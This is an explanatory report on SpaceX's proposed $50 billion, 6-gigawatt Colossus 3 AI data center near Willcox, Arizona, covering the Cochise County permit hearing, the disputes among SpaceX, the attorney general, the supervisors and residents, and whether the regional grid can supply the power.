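# Colossus 3: SpaceX's proposed $50 billion AI campus near Willcox, Arizona

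## What SpaceX wants to build, where, and who decides

Colossus 3 is a data center for artificial intelligence (AI) that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, wants to build near the town of Willcox in southeastern Arizona. At full size it would draw about 6 gigawatts from the grid, and SpaceX estimates the investment at about $50 billion. The company cannot start without a permit from Cochise County, a rural county of about 125,000 people. The county's appointed Planning and Zoning Commission is due to hear the case and vote on 9 December 2026.

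SpaceX is asking for six gigawatts (GW) of power for Colossus 3. A gigawatt is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). The request equals nearly two-thirds of the record demand of Arizona Public Service, a utility that serves about 1.5 million homes and businesses (Occhino, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers*). Other recent data centers in the state are far smaller. County planners showed the commission examples in February: 72 MW in Glendale, and in Mesa one campus of 300 MW and one of at least 450 MW (Cochise County, 2026, *Data Centers*). SpaceX's request is about thirteen times the largest of those. If built, Colossus 3 would be Arizona's largest data center and one of the largest in the United States (Migoya, 2026, *SpaceX proposes massive data center in southern Arizona*).

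The site is about 80 miles east of Tucson, along U.S. Highway 191 south of the small community of Cochise. It is next to the Apache Generating Station, a coal and natural gas power plant, and near the Willcox Playa, a dry lakebed where tens of thousands of sandhill cranes spend the winter. No fire district covers the land, as the local news site Tucson Daily Brief reported in *Emergency panel wants responder study, battery data for AI data center* (2026).

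SpaceX would buy its electricity through two member-controlled utilities. Sulphur Springs Valley Electric Cooperative (SSVEC) sells power to homes and businesses in the area. Arizona Electric Power Cooperative (AEPCO) supplies power wholesale and owns the Apache plant. An electric service agreement between SpaceX and the cooperatives would set the price and terms, and it needs approval from the Arizona Corporation Commission, the elected state body that regulates utilities. AEPCO also owns about 400 acres of the proposed site.

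### Why a rocket company builds data centers

In February 2026 SpaceX absorbed xAI, Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models. It thereby gained xAI's Colossus data centers in the Memphis area, which is why the new project is called Colossus 3. SpaceX listed its shares in June. By the third quarter, its AI business was bringing in more than half of its revenue, according to Reuters' *SpaceX plans over $74 billion investment in Texas, Arizona AI campuses* (2026).

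A good part of that business is renting out computing capacity. SpaceX signed rental deals in May with Anthropic and in June with Google, both of which make models that compete with Grok, according to Mehraj (2026), in *SpaceX plans Texas data center expansion, The Information reports*. Occhino describes these rentals as central to what investors think SpaceX is worth. The later stages of the Arizona campus would therefore probably depend on how much other AI companies will pay for computing some years from now, which neither the county nor the cooperatives can do much about.

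On 12 November SpaceX announced that it would spend more than $74 billion on two campuses, roughly $50 billion of it in Arizona and more than $24 billion at Starbase, the Texas city around its launch site. The Texas campus would generate its own electricity from natural gas instead of drawing on the public grid. On 16 November the state's environmental agency issued an air permit for 35 turbines totaling 750 MW.

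### The design

SpaceX set out its current plan for Arizona in a 175-page application dated 30 November, which it asked the county to use instead of the earlier version. Tucson Daily Brief's *Cochise County Planning and Zoning Commission* (2026) summarizes the application, which proposes up to nine single-story computing buildings of about 493,000 square feet (just over 11 acres) each. SpaceX would build them in four phases and wants to begin construction of the first in April 2027, less than five months after the hearing.

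The nine buildings would have about 4.4 million square feet of floor space in total. If they shared the power evenly, each would draw roughly 670 MW, more than the entire Mesa project, which is listed at 450 MW. The Mesa project has about 3.1 million square feet, so Colossus 3 would use about thirteen times the power in less than one and a half times the space. Nearly all of that electricity would turn into heat, and the equipment that removes it would be the tallest on the site. The buildings would be just under 39 feet high, but SpaceX wants permission to build cooling equipment and water tanks up to 80 feet high.

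The campus would use dry cooling. Liquid circulates in sealed loops past the computers and carries their heat to fans, which blow it into the air without evaporating water. SpaceX estimates that the finished campus would use about 7 to 10 acre-feet of water a year, mostly for drinking and restrooms. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons.

The plan also includes about 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries, which could in principle run the entire campus at full load for four hours. SpaceX describes the campus as a customer that can cut back when the grid is under strain, and the batteries would presumably help with that. Each building would also have about 10 MW of natural-gas standby generators. Together they would supply around 90 MW, or 1.5% of the full load, which is enough to run essential systems during an outage but far too little for the computing. SpaceX proposes no power plant on the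 site, so the rest of the power would have to come from the grid.

Three of SpaceX's requests go beyond what the county normally allows on rural land. The company wants to build higher than the usual limit of 30 feet and to cover half of the site with buildings and equipment, instead of the usual maximum of a quarter. It also wants to build around the clock, although the county's rules for data centers restrict construction to weekdays between 6 a.m. and 7 p.m.

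### How 747 acres became 1,351

The first application, dated 30 October, covered about 747 acres in 31 parcels next to the power plant. AEPCO owned a little over half of that land, and Southline Transmission, a power-line developer, owned the rest. The 30 November version covers about 1,351 acres in 51 parcels. SpaceX added 19 neighboring parcels and one large tract across the highway.

| Land | Acres (about) | Who holds it | Use in the current plan | In the county's hearing notice? |
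|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEPCO land | 400 | AEPCO | Part of the northern property, site of all nine computing buildings | Yes |
| 19 neighboring parcels | 397 | SpaceX owns about 33 acres and has the rest under contract | Part of the same northern property | No |
| Southline land | 348 | Southline Transmission | No computing buildings | Yes |
| Tract west of U.S. 191 | 206 | Under contract to SpaceX | Construction staging and worker parking | No |

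When SpaceX enlarged the site, it moved all nine buildings onto a northern property of about 797 acres. The notice that told neighbors about the hearing left out almost half of that property. In response, county staff have proposed that the permit at first cover only the original 747 acres, and that staff be allowed to add land later without a second commission vote. On the day of approval, the permit would therefore cover about half of the land where SpaceX now wants its computing buildings, plus the Southline tract, where it no longer plans any. The county could permit the staging and parking area separately.

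### What $50 billion could cover

The $50 billion figure is SpaceX's own. The company gave it as "roughly $50 billion" in the November announcement and as "$50B+" in a post on X two weeks later. Its county application contains no total at all, as Tucson Daily Brief pointed out in *SpaceX asks Cochise County to keep its Dec. 9 data center hearing* (2026). (The site's editor, Nicholas De Leon, discloses that an AI model drafted that article from SpaceX's letter and post and from county records before he edited it.)

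The $50 billion budget for 6 GW comes to about $8.3 billion per gigawatt, which looks low for an AI data center with its computers installed when compared with SpaceX's other project. That project, a Texas campus with 750 MW of turbines, has a price of more than $24 billion, or at least $32 billion per gigawatt. This is nearly four times the Arizona rate, and at that price 6 GW would cost more than $190 billion. The comparison is rough because the Texas campus also needs a power plant, and SpaceX may plan to add more turbines there than the current permit allows. But a 750 MW gas plant costs a small fraction of $24 billion, so the plant cannot account for much of the gap.

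The $50 billion may exclude most of the campus's chips, which are usually the largest single cost of an AI data center. It would then cover things like land, buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and batteries, and perhaps the $3.6 billion in grid upgrades that SpaceX has offered to pay for. Alternatively, it may include chips but cover only the beginning of the project. At $32 billion per gigawatt, $50 billion would equip about 1.6 GW, close to one of the four phases if they are similar in size.

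SpaceX has not settled the matter in its application, and Reuters' account of the announcement contains no breakdown. The first reading better fits the company's use of the number as the price of the whole campus, but that is a guess about intent. Any forecast of local tax revenue that starts from $50 billion therefore uses a figure SpaceX has not yet defined. The split between chips and buildings also affects how long the taxable value would last, because chips wear out or go out of date within years, while a building can stand for decades.

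### From the filing to the hearing

SpaceX applied through a company called Tombstone Resources LLC, which filed on 30 October. SpaceX's name did not appear in the application. On 4 November Riley Trettel, who heads SpaceX's energy and supercomputer department, spoke for the project at a community meeting and told residents to expect lower electricity bills and property taxes. The county issued its hearing notice the next day, and by 6 November the Arizona Republic was reporting the data center as a SpaceX project.

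In its $74 billion announcement on 12 November, SpaceX said the Arizona campus would bring about 5,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones. The same day, the county's Local Emergency Planning Committee, an advisory body, adopted six recommendations on fire and emergency preparation at the site. By then, opponents had collected 2,400 signatures on a petition against the permit.

A week later, on 19 November, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, asked the commission to delay its vote until state and federal agencies had finished their reviews. SpaceX responded on 24 November with a letter asking the commission to vote as scheduled. Sheila McCorkle, the company's vice president for Starship legal, stated in the letter that Tombstone Resources is a wholly owned subsidiary and that "SpaceX will build, own and operate the campus." The updated application lists SpaceX as the applicant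 and Tombstone Resources as the applicant of record.

Musk announced the name Colossus 3 during this exchange, but reports disagree about the day. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026), relying on two Arizona broadcasters, dates his announcement on X to 27 November, which is probably at least a day late. Focal News' *Musk's SpaceX names Arizona AI supercomputer 'Colossus 3'* (2026) is dated 26 November, and Migoya's *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center* (2026) was published by 6:30 a.m. on the 27th. Tucson Daily Brief's long article from the early afternoon of 25 November does not use the name, so Musk most likely announced it on the 25th or 26th.

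Residents who wanted their written comments in the commission's hearing packet had to send them by noon on Friday, 27 November. SpaceX's new application, which enlarges the site and rearranges the buildings, is dated the following Monday, and the county added it to the packet on 3 December. Residents who met the deadline therefore commented on a plan that SpaceX then replaced. They have six days to read 175 pages before the hearing, where they can still speak about the new plan.

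On 1 December the county's three supervisors voted unanimously to tell Mayes in a letter that her request deserved no more consideration than one from any private citizen living outside the county (Tucson Daily Brief, *Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter*, 2026). By 2 December the county had posted a memo from its planning manager, Matthew Taylor, recommending approval of the project with 13 conditions. Davis (2026) reported the recommendation the next morning, amid heavy public opposition, in *Cochise County staff backs SpaceX’s $50B AI data center near Willcox*. Mayes had scheduled a town hall at Cochise Elementary School for that evening. The commission meets at 2 p.m. on 9 December, online and in Bisbee, the county seat.

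### How the county decides

Until this year Cochise County's zoning rules had no category for data centers. Staff proposed one before any developer had applied, and the commission backed it 9–0 in March. The proposal, which McLachlan (2026) presented to the supervisors in *Docket R-26-01 (Data Centers)*, would require a special use permit for a data center in every district that allows one, from rural land to heavy industry. An approval would pass to later owners of the land. The supervisors evidently adopted similar rules, since staff are now weighing SpaceX's request for an exception to the construction hours for data centers.

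A special use is a land use that the zoning allows only case by case, because it could affect its surroundings more than the uses a district permits outright. Staff cannot approve one themselves, so every request goes to the commission for a public hearing, according to the county's standard form, as filled in by one applicant (Faulk, *Special Use Application*, 2025). Before the hearing, staff check the request against ten points, including traffic, water, the surrounding land and public opinion. For Colossus 3 (case SU26-22), Taylor found that the project meets six points and partly meets two, and that two do not apply, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions* (2026). The commission does not have to follow him. It can approve the permit, attach conditions, refuse, or continue the hearing on a later date. Its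 decision is final unless someone appeals, as Cochise County (2023) also stated in a memo on solar plants. Appeals go to the Board of Supervisors, made up of Tom Crosby, Kathleen Gomez and Frank Antenori, the same three who voted on the letter to Mayes. In an earlier case, over a guest lodge, McLachlan (2022) gave the deadline for appeals as 15 calendar days after the commission acts. If that limit still holds, anyone who wants to challenge a decision made on 9 December has until 24 December.

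## Who wants the permit granted, delayed or refused, and why

SpaceX, three state lawmakers and the mayor of Benson, a small city west of Willcox, want the commission to grant the permit. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, wants the commission to wait. Most of the residents who have written or spoken about the project oppose it. The City of Willcox would accept the campus on certain terms. Much of the argument is about whether the county should decide on the land first and leave power, water and safety to the agencies responsible for them, or hear from those agencies before it decides.

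### The case for granting it now

SpaceX set out its case in a seven-page letter to the commission on 24 November, five days after Mayes asked for a delay. As Tucson Daily Brief reports it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The commission's vote settles whether the campus can go on this land, where, and on what conditions. It does not turn on any power.
2. Other agencies rule on the rest later. SpaceX cannot buy retail electricity until the Arizona Corporation Commission approves the service agreement. It cannot clear land until the county issues a clearing permit and accepts a drainage report, and until the state approves its highway entrance and its plans for dust and stormwater. It cannot put up a building without a building permit.
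3. A later hearing would not bring any of these approvals sooner. It would only push them back.
4. The commission should therefore keep the date and judge the application on its merits.

SpaceX offered to accept conditions instead of a delay. It would carry out all six of the emergency committee's recommendations at its own expense and pay for an independent review of its traffic study. It would also consult Fort Huachuca, an Army post that tests electronic equipment at the Willcox Playa, and address any written concerns before the first building permit is issued. It supports making its water commitments enforceable for the life of the campus. SpaceX refers readers to "Section 8" for the details, but Section 8 of the letter it posted online is about jobs.

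The third premise is true for some approvals but doubtful for others. A building permit must wait for the special use permit, so a later vote probably means later construction. But SpaceX and the cooperatives are still negotiating the electric service agreement, and once they sign it, the Corporation Commission could presumably review it whether or not the county had voted.

Representatives Lupe Diaz and Gail Griffin and Senator David Gowan, who represent Legislative District 19, which includes Cochise County, asked the commission to approve the project as submitted and not to make approval wait on other agencies, according to Tucson Daily Brief. Their request, read literally, is for a more generous permit than the one SpaceX says it would accept. Benson's mayor, Joe Konrad, the city manager, Greg Volker, and the Southeast Arizona Economic Development Group also wrote in favor.

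Some residents support the project. At a town hall that Mayes held on 3 December, one woman said she trusted the two power cooperatives and the county supervisors. Her trust has some basis, since local people elect the supervisors and the cooperatives belong to their members. SpaceX's letter also lets the cooperatives decide when the system is ready to serve each phase. But the cooperatives have a financial interest in the project, since both would earn money from the campus and AEPCO owns part of the land.

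A man from Willcox told the same meeting that opposing the data center would make him a hypocrite, because he uses his phone every day. He asked why there had been no similar outcry over Riverview, a large dairy that pumps groundwater nearby. Mayes answered that her office had stepped in there too. Another man argued that state law leaves decisions about land to counties. Mayes agreed, but said the state still enforces all its other laws.

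### The case for waiting

Mayes has experience with utility cases from serving on the Arizona Corporation Commission. Her letter of 19 November to the county's planning commission discusses power, water, roads, wildlife and battery fires on land outside any fire district. An unsigned Focal News article, *Mayes Urges Cochise County to Halt SpaceX Data Center Vote* (2026), reports that she also suggested the military might need to assess the campus's electromagnetic effects. The Arizona Attorney General's Office announced the letter and the town hall together in *Attorney General Mayes Urges Cochise County to Delay Vote*.

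She wants the commission to postpone its vote until state and federal agencies finish reviewing the project's effects. She also says SpaceX has not adequately explained where all the power would come from, and that residents deserve these answers before officials approve something this large. If the commission votes anyway, she asks that the permit not take effect, and that no building permits be issued, until the project has every state and federal approval. The conditions proposed by county staff don't go that far. They require the cooperatives' sign-off before each phase is connected to power.

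Nearly 300 people came to the town hall in the Cochise Elementary School gym, according to *Cochise County residents voice opposition to proposed SpaceX data center* (Mendoza, 2026). Mayes put more weight there on a different reason for her request, saying she did not believe that any of SpaceX's promises were in an enforceable agreement. She had learned from regulating utilities that "you better get it in writing" (Tucson Daily Brief, *At Cochise town hall, Mayes says she'll help write a bill*, 2026). Her staff had met SpaceX by video two days earlier and got some answers, but not the ones they thought they needed. She wants the company to take questions at a public meeting, which she compared to the sworn testimony that utility executives gave when she was a commissioner.

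She gave two examples. In January her office reached an $11 million settlement with Riverview that pays to replace dried-up wells near the dairy. The other was Colossus 1, the first of the Memphis data centers. She said the company promised to run it on power from the local utility, then did not want to wait and installed refurbished jet engines. On the day of the town hall, SpaceX told Tucson Daily Brief that the Arizona campus would have "no gas turbines and no on-site power plant."

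Both examples support written commitments better than they support a delay. The Riverview settlement came after the wells had failed, so it does show that acting late can do harm. But the commission could attach a binding condition on water or gas turbines on 9 December if it had the wording ready. A delay would help only if the commission used the time to learn more or to get firmer terms. Many of the people in the gym seem to have wanted such terms. *Residents seek binding pledges on SpaceX data center near Willcox* (Davis, 2026) reported calls for binding pledges on water, power and jobs.

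Mayes has wanted a statewide pause on new data centers since August, when the Arizona Attorney General's Office quoted her as saying that Arizona may be among the states most exposed to excessive development. She cannot impose one herself because, as ABC15 explained, it would take an act of the Legislature, which returns in January. She told the town hall that her office would help write the bill, though she said she was "not flatly opposed to data centers."

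Postponing the vote could matter much more than the letters to the commission suggest. If the commission approves the permit on 9 December, SpaceX will have it before the Legislature can pass any pause, but if the vote slips to the spring, the Legislature could act first. A pause would need legislators' votes and the governor's signature, and its effect on projects already in the queue would depend on the bill's wording.

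### The supervisors' reply

Mayes wrote to the planning commission, but the three county supervisors decided to answer her themselves and approved their letter 3–0 on 1 December. Frank Antenori, the chairman, had already attacked her position in what *Cochise County supervisor blasts AG Mayes over SpaceX concerns* (Cree, 2026) called a sharp rebuke.

The supervisors argue that state law gives counties, not the attorney general, the power to decide how people use land, and they complain that Mayes cited no law in her letter. Like SpaceX, they say the permit would begin the process, with state and federal reviews to follow, so asking for the expert studies first puts "the cart before the horse." Citing the developer's job estimates, they add that any unwarranted delay would "cause real-world harm to working people in the area."

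At the meeting, which Tucson Daily Brief covered, Antenori described the steps after an approval, from a contract with the county to state permits and finally building permits. He said outside experts would check the plans and that he expected the process to take months. Kathleen Gomez, another supervisor, said that an approval would not make the project "a done deal" and that it could still be stopped. Most of the 15 members of the public who spoke criticized the letter, the board or the data center, and two supported sending the letter.

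Much of the rest of the letter is about Mayes. The supervisors mention that she lost Cochise County by more than 10 percentage points in November, and they question whether she wants the delay for political gain. They also ask her to answer six questions in writing:

- Why is she holding a town hall, and will she give the county what people say there for its official record?
- How does taking a side before the hearing fit with a fair process, public participation and the rights of property owners?
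- Did her office talk to the state's environmental and water agencies, Fort Huachuca, the cooperatives or the Corporation Commission before she wrote?
- Does she want the delay so that a statewide pause can take effect, or does she plan to use the threat of a lawsuit to stop the project?
- How many times has her office asked a local board to delay a data center hearing?
- Will she tell people not to harass the commission's volunteer members?

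The fourth question has the most substance. Two days later, Mayes confirmed that she would back a bill for a pause, and when a resident asked her to seek a court order to stop the vote, she did not say whether she would. This doesn't prove that she made her request because of the bill, but it makes the supervisors' suspicion reasonable.

The second question also applies to the board, which would hear any appeal. Its members have now signed a letter that repeats the developer's job figures and warns against delay. Before voting, they cut a sentence about the county's responsibility to weigh the project's economic benefits, perhaps to look less committed. A resident who expects to lose at the commission could still reasonably wonder how open-minded the board is.

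The supervisors' dispute with Mayes predates Colossus 3. It began in July, after Aluminum Dynamics dropped plans for a recycling plant in Benson. The supervisors had the county attorney look into whether Mayes had exceeded her authority by intervening in local development projects, and the county asked her office for records. Her office says it handed over everything except what the law allows it to withhold. On 24 November the board voted 3–0 to let the county attorney go to court and share legal work with the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Phoenix that also files lawsuits. Tucson Daily Brief's *Cochise supervisors to answer attorney general's call to delay SpaceX data center* (2026) reports that the written agreement is backdated to 2 October, which keeps everything the county and the institute have shared since then private. The dispute doesn't directly affect the permit,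 but it helps explain the tone of the letter.

### Where the two sides actually disagree on timing

Mayes and the supervisors disagree less about the law than their letters suggest. Mayes said in a radio interview on 3 December that it is "within the county's right" to move ahead with an initial approval, and the supervisors accept that other agencies could still stop the project. They disagree mainly about whether those later reviews can make up for what the commission does not know when it votes.

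The Corporation Commission can still deny the campus retail power by rejecting its electric service agreement, even if the county grants the permit. But each agency reviews only its own subject. The highway department will study an entrance on U.S. 191, and the environmental agency will study dust. The county planning commission, and the supervisors on appeal, are responsible for deciding whether the site is suitable for a 6 GW campus at all. If a later review finds something that would have changed the planning commission's decision, the commission has no obvious way to revoke the permit.

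Fort Huachuca, an Army post, told the county that the site lies inside its electronics testing range, and it wants SpaceX to submit the campus's batteries to the Defense Department for review. County staff would handle that at the building permit stage. The supervisors see this as the process working as intended, since no batteries would have been installed by then, while Mayes sees it as the commission approving the campus without knowing whether the military objects.

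Mayes's fallback request would keep the hearing on its date, and SpaceX could not use the power without state approval anyway. But the request would make the permit depend on "every" approval, and SpaceX plans to build in four phases, the last of which may be years from approval. Taken literally, the condition could delay the first building until agencies had cleared the ninth, and SpaceX wants to break ground in April. A permit that took effect phase by phase would avoid this. It would also be closer to what county staff propose, although staff would rely on the cooperatives' word about power, while Mayes wants the agencies' approvals.

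### The case for refusing it

Opposition appeared within a week of the filing. KYMA's *Data center proposal sparks pushback from some Cochise County residents* (2026), an NBC News report, described it as immediate. A group called Stop Cochise Data Center, whose slogan is "Residents deserve a say," runs a website with a petition, a list of what it sees as flaws in the application, and papers on noise and sandhill cranes. Davis (2026), in *Southern Arizona residents blast SpaceX data center proposal*, reports that residents at a public meeting in Sierra Vista, the county's largest city, objected to the project's energy and water use, its noise, and its harm to air quality and wildlife.

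The opponents differ in their objections but share a common argument. They say that some wells in the Willcox basin have already gone dry, and one resident pointed the supervisors to state maps that show the ground sinking and cracking near the Apache plant. They also argue that a campus of this size would add heat, noise and traffic next to people's homes and where cranes spend the winter, and that the jobs may go to people from elsewhere. County staff concede that SpaceX cannot fully mitigate the dust and noise. If no set of conditions can fix these problems, the opponents argue, the site is wrong and the commission should refuse the permit.

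Some objections are specific to the place. One woman told the supervisors that the mountains around the basin, and the cold night air that traps warmth near the ground, would hold in the heat from the computers. She quoted SpaceX's representative, Riley Trettel, who had said the day before that the company was "simply trying to get the heat from the GPUs into the environment" (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing). At the town hall, a woman who rescues horses less than two miles from the site asked how anyone would protect the people who live there. A parent asked about the health of children at the school where the town hall was held.

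There are also two complaints about how the county has behaved. The first is that it is moving too fast, and the timeline supports this. Only 40 days separate the filing from the hearing, and SpaceX replaced its application after the deadline for written comments had passed. Several people at the town hall said they had not had time to read the hearing documents. Antenori says of the county's pace, "We are not doing it any faster or any slower than anybody else." That may well be true, but a schedule that works for a guest lodge may not be long enough for what would be the largest data center in Arizona. Some speakers similarly said the county's rules were not written with a project this big in mind.

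The second complaint is secrecy, and the evidence for it is more mixed. SpaceX did file under another company's name. One speaker claimed that the supervisors had signed secrecy agreements, but Antenori denied it and no evidence has emerged to contradict him. Another resident accused the board of withholding communications about data centers that she had requested. A third asked each supervisor when they first heard of plans for a data center campus, whether anyone had asked them to keep quiet, and whether they had conflicts of interest. The supervisors did not answer at that meeting.

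The same morning, the supervisors approved AEPCO's request for the county to give up a 30-foot strip of land reserved for public use since 1971. They approved it in a single vote with 18 other routine items. A resident tied the request to the data center, but it is unclear whether the two are related, and the supervisors did not say.

One resident also accused the board of breaking promises that the county would amend its data center rules with residents' input and that new data centers would be no larger than 200 to 400 MW. Her account is hard to check, but no such limit is blocking SpaceX now, since planning staff have recommended approving 6,000 MW.

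Complaints about haste and secrecy are arguments for delaying the permit, and several of the people who made them asked only that the county not decide now. The case for refusing it rests on opponents' other argument, that the campus would do unacceptable harm near Willcox however long it is studied. Some residents described as "opposed" clearly believe that, while others might settle for a later hearing and promises they could enforce.

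### What Willcox wants in return

The City of Willcox told the county that it "is not opposed to the proposal." It asked for public meetings in Willcox, a plan for SpaceX to offset twice the water it uses by paying to reduce nearby farm pumping, and a written agreement on community benefits.

Willcox probably takes this position because it has little power to block the project but some chance of improving it, although the city may give different reasons. It is the nearest town and would feel many of the effects, but the site is outside its limits and the county makes the decision. The time to ask for improvements is before the vote, while SpaceX still needs goodwill. A separate written agreement also makes sense for Willcox because the development agreement that county staff propose would be between SpaceX and the county, and might include nothing specifically for the city.

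SpaceX has said it will keep meeting with residents, including in Willcox, so the first request should be easy to meet. The others would cost money. Mayes similarly suggested on the radio that SpaceX could be asked to pay for more state troopers or higher teacher pay, and asked whether it would buy out homeowners near the site. Unlike Mayes, Willcox has not asked the commission to wait for the answers.

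### What the comments and the ballots show

County staff counted more than 1,000 public comments and described them as "overwhelmingly opposed." The letters against the project fill 2,672 pages, and those in favor fill 216. Staff still listed public input among the criteria the project meets, presumably because they were judging whether the public had a chance to comment rather than whether the comments were favorable.

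The page counts are almost useless as a measure of opinion, because a single letter with a long report attached can run to more pages than a hundred short ones. The number of comments is a better measure, but people who feel threatened by a project are more likely to write than people who mildly like it, and organized groups on either side can bring in letters that individuals would not have sent. Comments may also come from outside the county. Even a thousand comments from a thousand different residents would represent less than 1% of the county's 125,000 people, and nobody could work out from them what the other 99% think.

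SpaceX says it mailed postcards to nearly 51,000 addresses in the county on 23 November, four days before the comment deadline. This adds to the uncertainty, because anyone who first heard of the project from a postcard had very little time to comment, whether they supported or opposed it.

At the supervisors' meeting on the morning of 24 November, five of the six people who spoke about the data center opposed it, as did most of the 40 or more who spoke at the town hall. These speakers chose to attend, and many may be the same people, so their comments are not independent evidence of what the majority thinks. But they show that many residents care enough to spend an evening or a weekday morning on the issue, and supporters have so far not turned out in similar numbers. Residents also objected before SpaceX was involved. When the county was writing its data center rules this spring, most of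 the comments it received opposed data centers in general, according to a staff memo (Cochise County, 2026).

The supervisors have a different measure of local opinion in Mayes's defeat in the county in November, but it is weak evidence about Colossus 3. The election was on 3 November, four days after the filing and a day before Trettel presented the project at a community meeting. Voters could have known about Mayes's call in August for a statewide pause, but they were choosing an attorney general and had other issues to weigh. Mayes is also a Democrat, and Cochise County usually votes Republican.

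Opposition to data centers in Arizona doesn't follow party lines very closely. In January, Deseret News (2026) found local resistance in strongly Democratic Tucson, conservative-leaning Marana, and Chandler, a Republican suburb of Phoenix. Many people in Cochise County may have voted against Mayes and also dislike the data center.

In Marana, opponents planned a referendum after the town council unanimously approved rezoning for a data center. Residents of Cochise County probably cannot do the same. Voters can challenge a rezoning because it changes the law, but a special use permit generally counts as a decision under existing rules. Mayes said at the town hall that residents should get to vote on data center proposals, but that would take a new state law.

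The November result that matters most for Colossus 3 may be the election of Clara Pratte and Jonathon Hill to the Arizona Corporation Commission. Both attended the town hall, where Mayes pointed out that questions about the project's power may come before them.

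## Whether the grid can supply six gigawatts

The power system around Willcox cannot supply 6 GW today, or even the 1.5 GW that the first phase would need. The cooperatives would have to build new power plants or buy power from other companies' plants, and someone would have to build lines to carry the power. The first phase looks hard but possible within a few years. The full 6 GW is so far only a request, because SpaceX and the cooperatives have not signed a contract for any of it.

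### How large the request is

*SSVEC members voice opposition to SpaceX data center at co-op board meeting* (De Leon, 2026) attributes the 1.5 GW figure to SSVEC's project website. One member at the meeting called the project's growth from one gigawatt to six "a delta that I could not comprehend."

AEPCO is a small supplier by comparison. Under the name Arizona G&T Cooperatives, it serves about 400,000 people in three states through six local cooperatives, and it gives the Apache plant's gross capacity as 605 MW. In 2018 AEPCO counted 617 MW across its fleet, including power bought under contract. A solar and battery plant that opened beside Apache in December 2025 can supply up to 261 MW more, for a total of about 880 MW. That total is rough because AEPCO's units and contracts have changed since 2018. The first phase of the campus alone would need about 1.7 times that amount, and the finished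 campus nearly seven times.

Arizona's power plants had a summer capacity of 32.9 GW in 2024. Six gigawatts is about 18% of that, slightly below Mayes's estimate that the campus would need close to 20% of the state's capacity (Davis, 2026, *Mayes says SpaceX data center could put Arizona's energy supply at risk*). Six gigawatts is also nearly two-thirds of Arizona Public Service's record peak demand.

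The number of homes that 6 GW can supply depends on when they use it. Voltgrid News repeats an estimate by KJZZ, a Phoenix public radio station, that 6 GW is enough for 4.5 million homes. That may be right for average use over a year. At the summer peak, when air conditioning drives up demand, 6 GW would cover fewer than a million of Arizona Public Service's 1.5 million customers.

Running at a constant 6 GW for all 8,760 hours of the year, the campus would use about 53 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, where 1 TWh is 1,000 GWh. That is 45% of the 116 TWh that all of Arizona's power plants generated in 2024. It is also about as much as the state's natural-gas plants generated in 2025, and 1.7 times the annual output of Palo Verde, the nuclear plant west of Phoenix that generates more electricity in a year than any other American power plant. Actual use would be somewhat lower because a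 data center rarely runs all its equipment at full power.

Supplying the campus's energy over a whole year is easier than meeting its demand at peak hours. Arizona's plants produced about 13 GW on average in 2024, only 40% of their summer capacity. This is partly because solar panels produce nothing at night, but many gas plants also sit idle for much of the year and could run more. Supply is tightest on summer evenings, when people still need air conditioning and solar output is falling. If the campus is to draw 6 GW in those hours too, somebody has to build new capacity for it.

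### The path from power plant to campus

Electricity for Colossus 3 would travel from power plants over high-voltage lines to substations, which lower the voltage, and from there to the campus. AEPCO would supply wholesale power and transmission, and SSVEC would sell the power to SpaceX.

| Link | What exists | What the campus would need | Who would build or arrange it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
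| Power plants | Apache (605 MW) and the 261 MW solar and battery plant beside it | 1.5 GW at first, 6 GW in the end | AEPCO, or companies that sell to it | No contract sets a date |
| High-voltage lines | AEPCO's 230-kilovolt lines near Apache | Room for several times today's flow | AEPCO; Southline's role is unclear | No contract sets a date |
| Substations | Apache and Cochise substations | New or larger ones for the campus | The cooperatives, with SpaceX paying | Before each phase connects |
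| Retail service | SSVEC's existing service area | An approved electric service agreement | SpaceX, SSVEC and AEPCO | Before SpaceX can buy retail power |
| Campus | No computing buildings | Nine buildings and 24 GWh of batteries | SpaceX | Construction from April 2027 |

Apache itself has little spare power for the campus. GridInfo's *Apache Station* puts its output at 851 GWh over three months of summer 2025, an average of about 390 MW. Even if AEPCO had run all 605 MW continuously, the extra power would have covered only about a seventh of the first phase. The actual surplus was probably smaller, since Global Energy Monitor's *Apache Generating Station* lists some units as out of operation and AEPCO already buys power from others at the summer peak.

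AEPCO has been adding capacity, but it planned these projects for its existing members and partners. Trico Electric Cooperative's *ACC Approves AEPCO Natural Gas Units* (2022) reports that the Corporation Commission approved financing for fast-ramping gas units at Apache that year, and that a neighboring cooperative agreed to buy some of their output. ED3's *Apache Solar II Successfully Enters Commercial Operation* reports that another Arizona utility has 38 MW of the new solar plant and an equal share of its batteries. AEPCO also wants to build a plant, Mohave Energy Park, in northwestern Arizona. It was still waiting for the air permit in March 2026, when it sent state regulators a supplement to its application.

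More solar was supposed to follow. In January 2025 Arizona Electric Power Cooperative (2025) announced a $485 million federal award for solar farms, batteries and the retirement of its coal units. The plan included 730 MW of solar and 2,910 MWh of batteries for 40 cooperatives and public utilities. Even if SpaceX got all the solar power, it would meet about an eighth of the campus's full load at midday.

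So AEPCO would need either to build far more than it ever has or to buy large amounts of power from others. Purchases could plausibly cover the first phase. In spring 2025, Arizona Public Service told regulators that it would add more than 1,550 MW of solar and batteries and 175 MW of gas that summer, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission (2025). A big Arizona utility can therefore add more than 1.5 GW in a year when the projects are already in development, although solar and batteries can't deliver that much around the clock. At that pace, adding six gigawatts would take about three and a half years if all the new capacity went to SpaceX.

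Others want the same power. Mayes's office counts more than 180 data centers running, under construction or planned in Arizona, not including Colossus 3. The cooperatives told the state this summer that they were talking with several large customers.

Utilities also keep spare plants for breakdowns and heat waves. Arizona Public Service planned for 1,620 MW of reserves on top of a forecast peak of 8,491 MW in 2025, a margin of about 19%. The same margin for Colossus 3 would add more than 1.1 GW and bring the total above 7 GW. AEPCO could hold less in reserve if SpaceX agreed to use less power during shortages.

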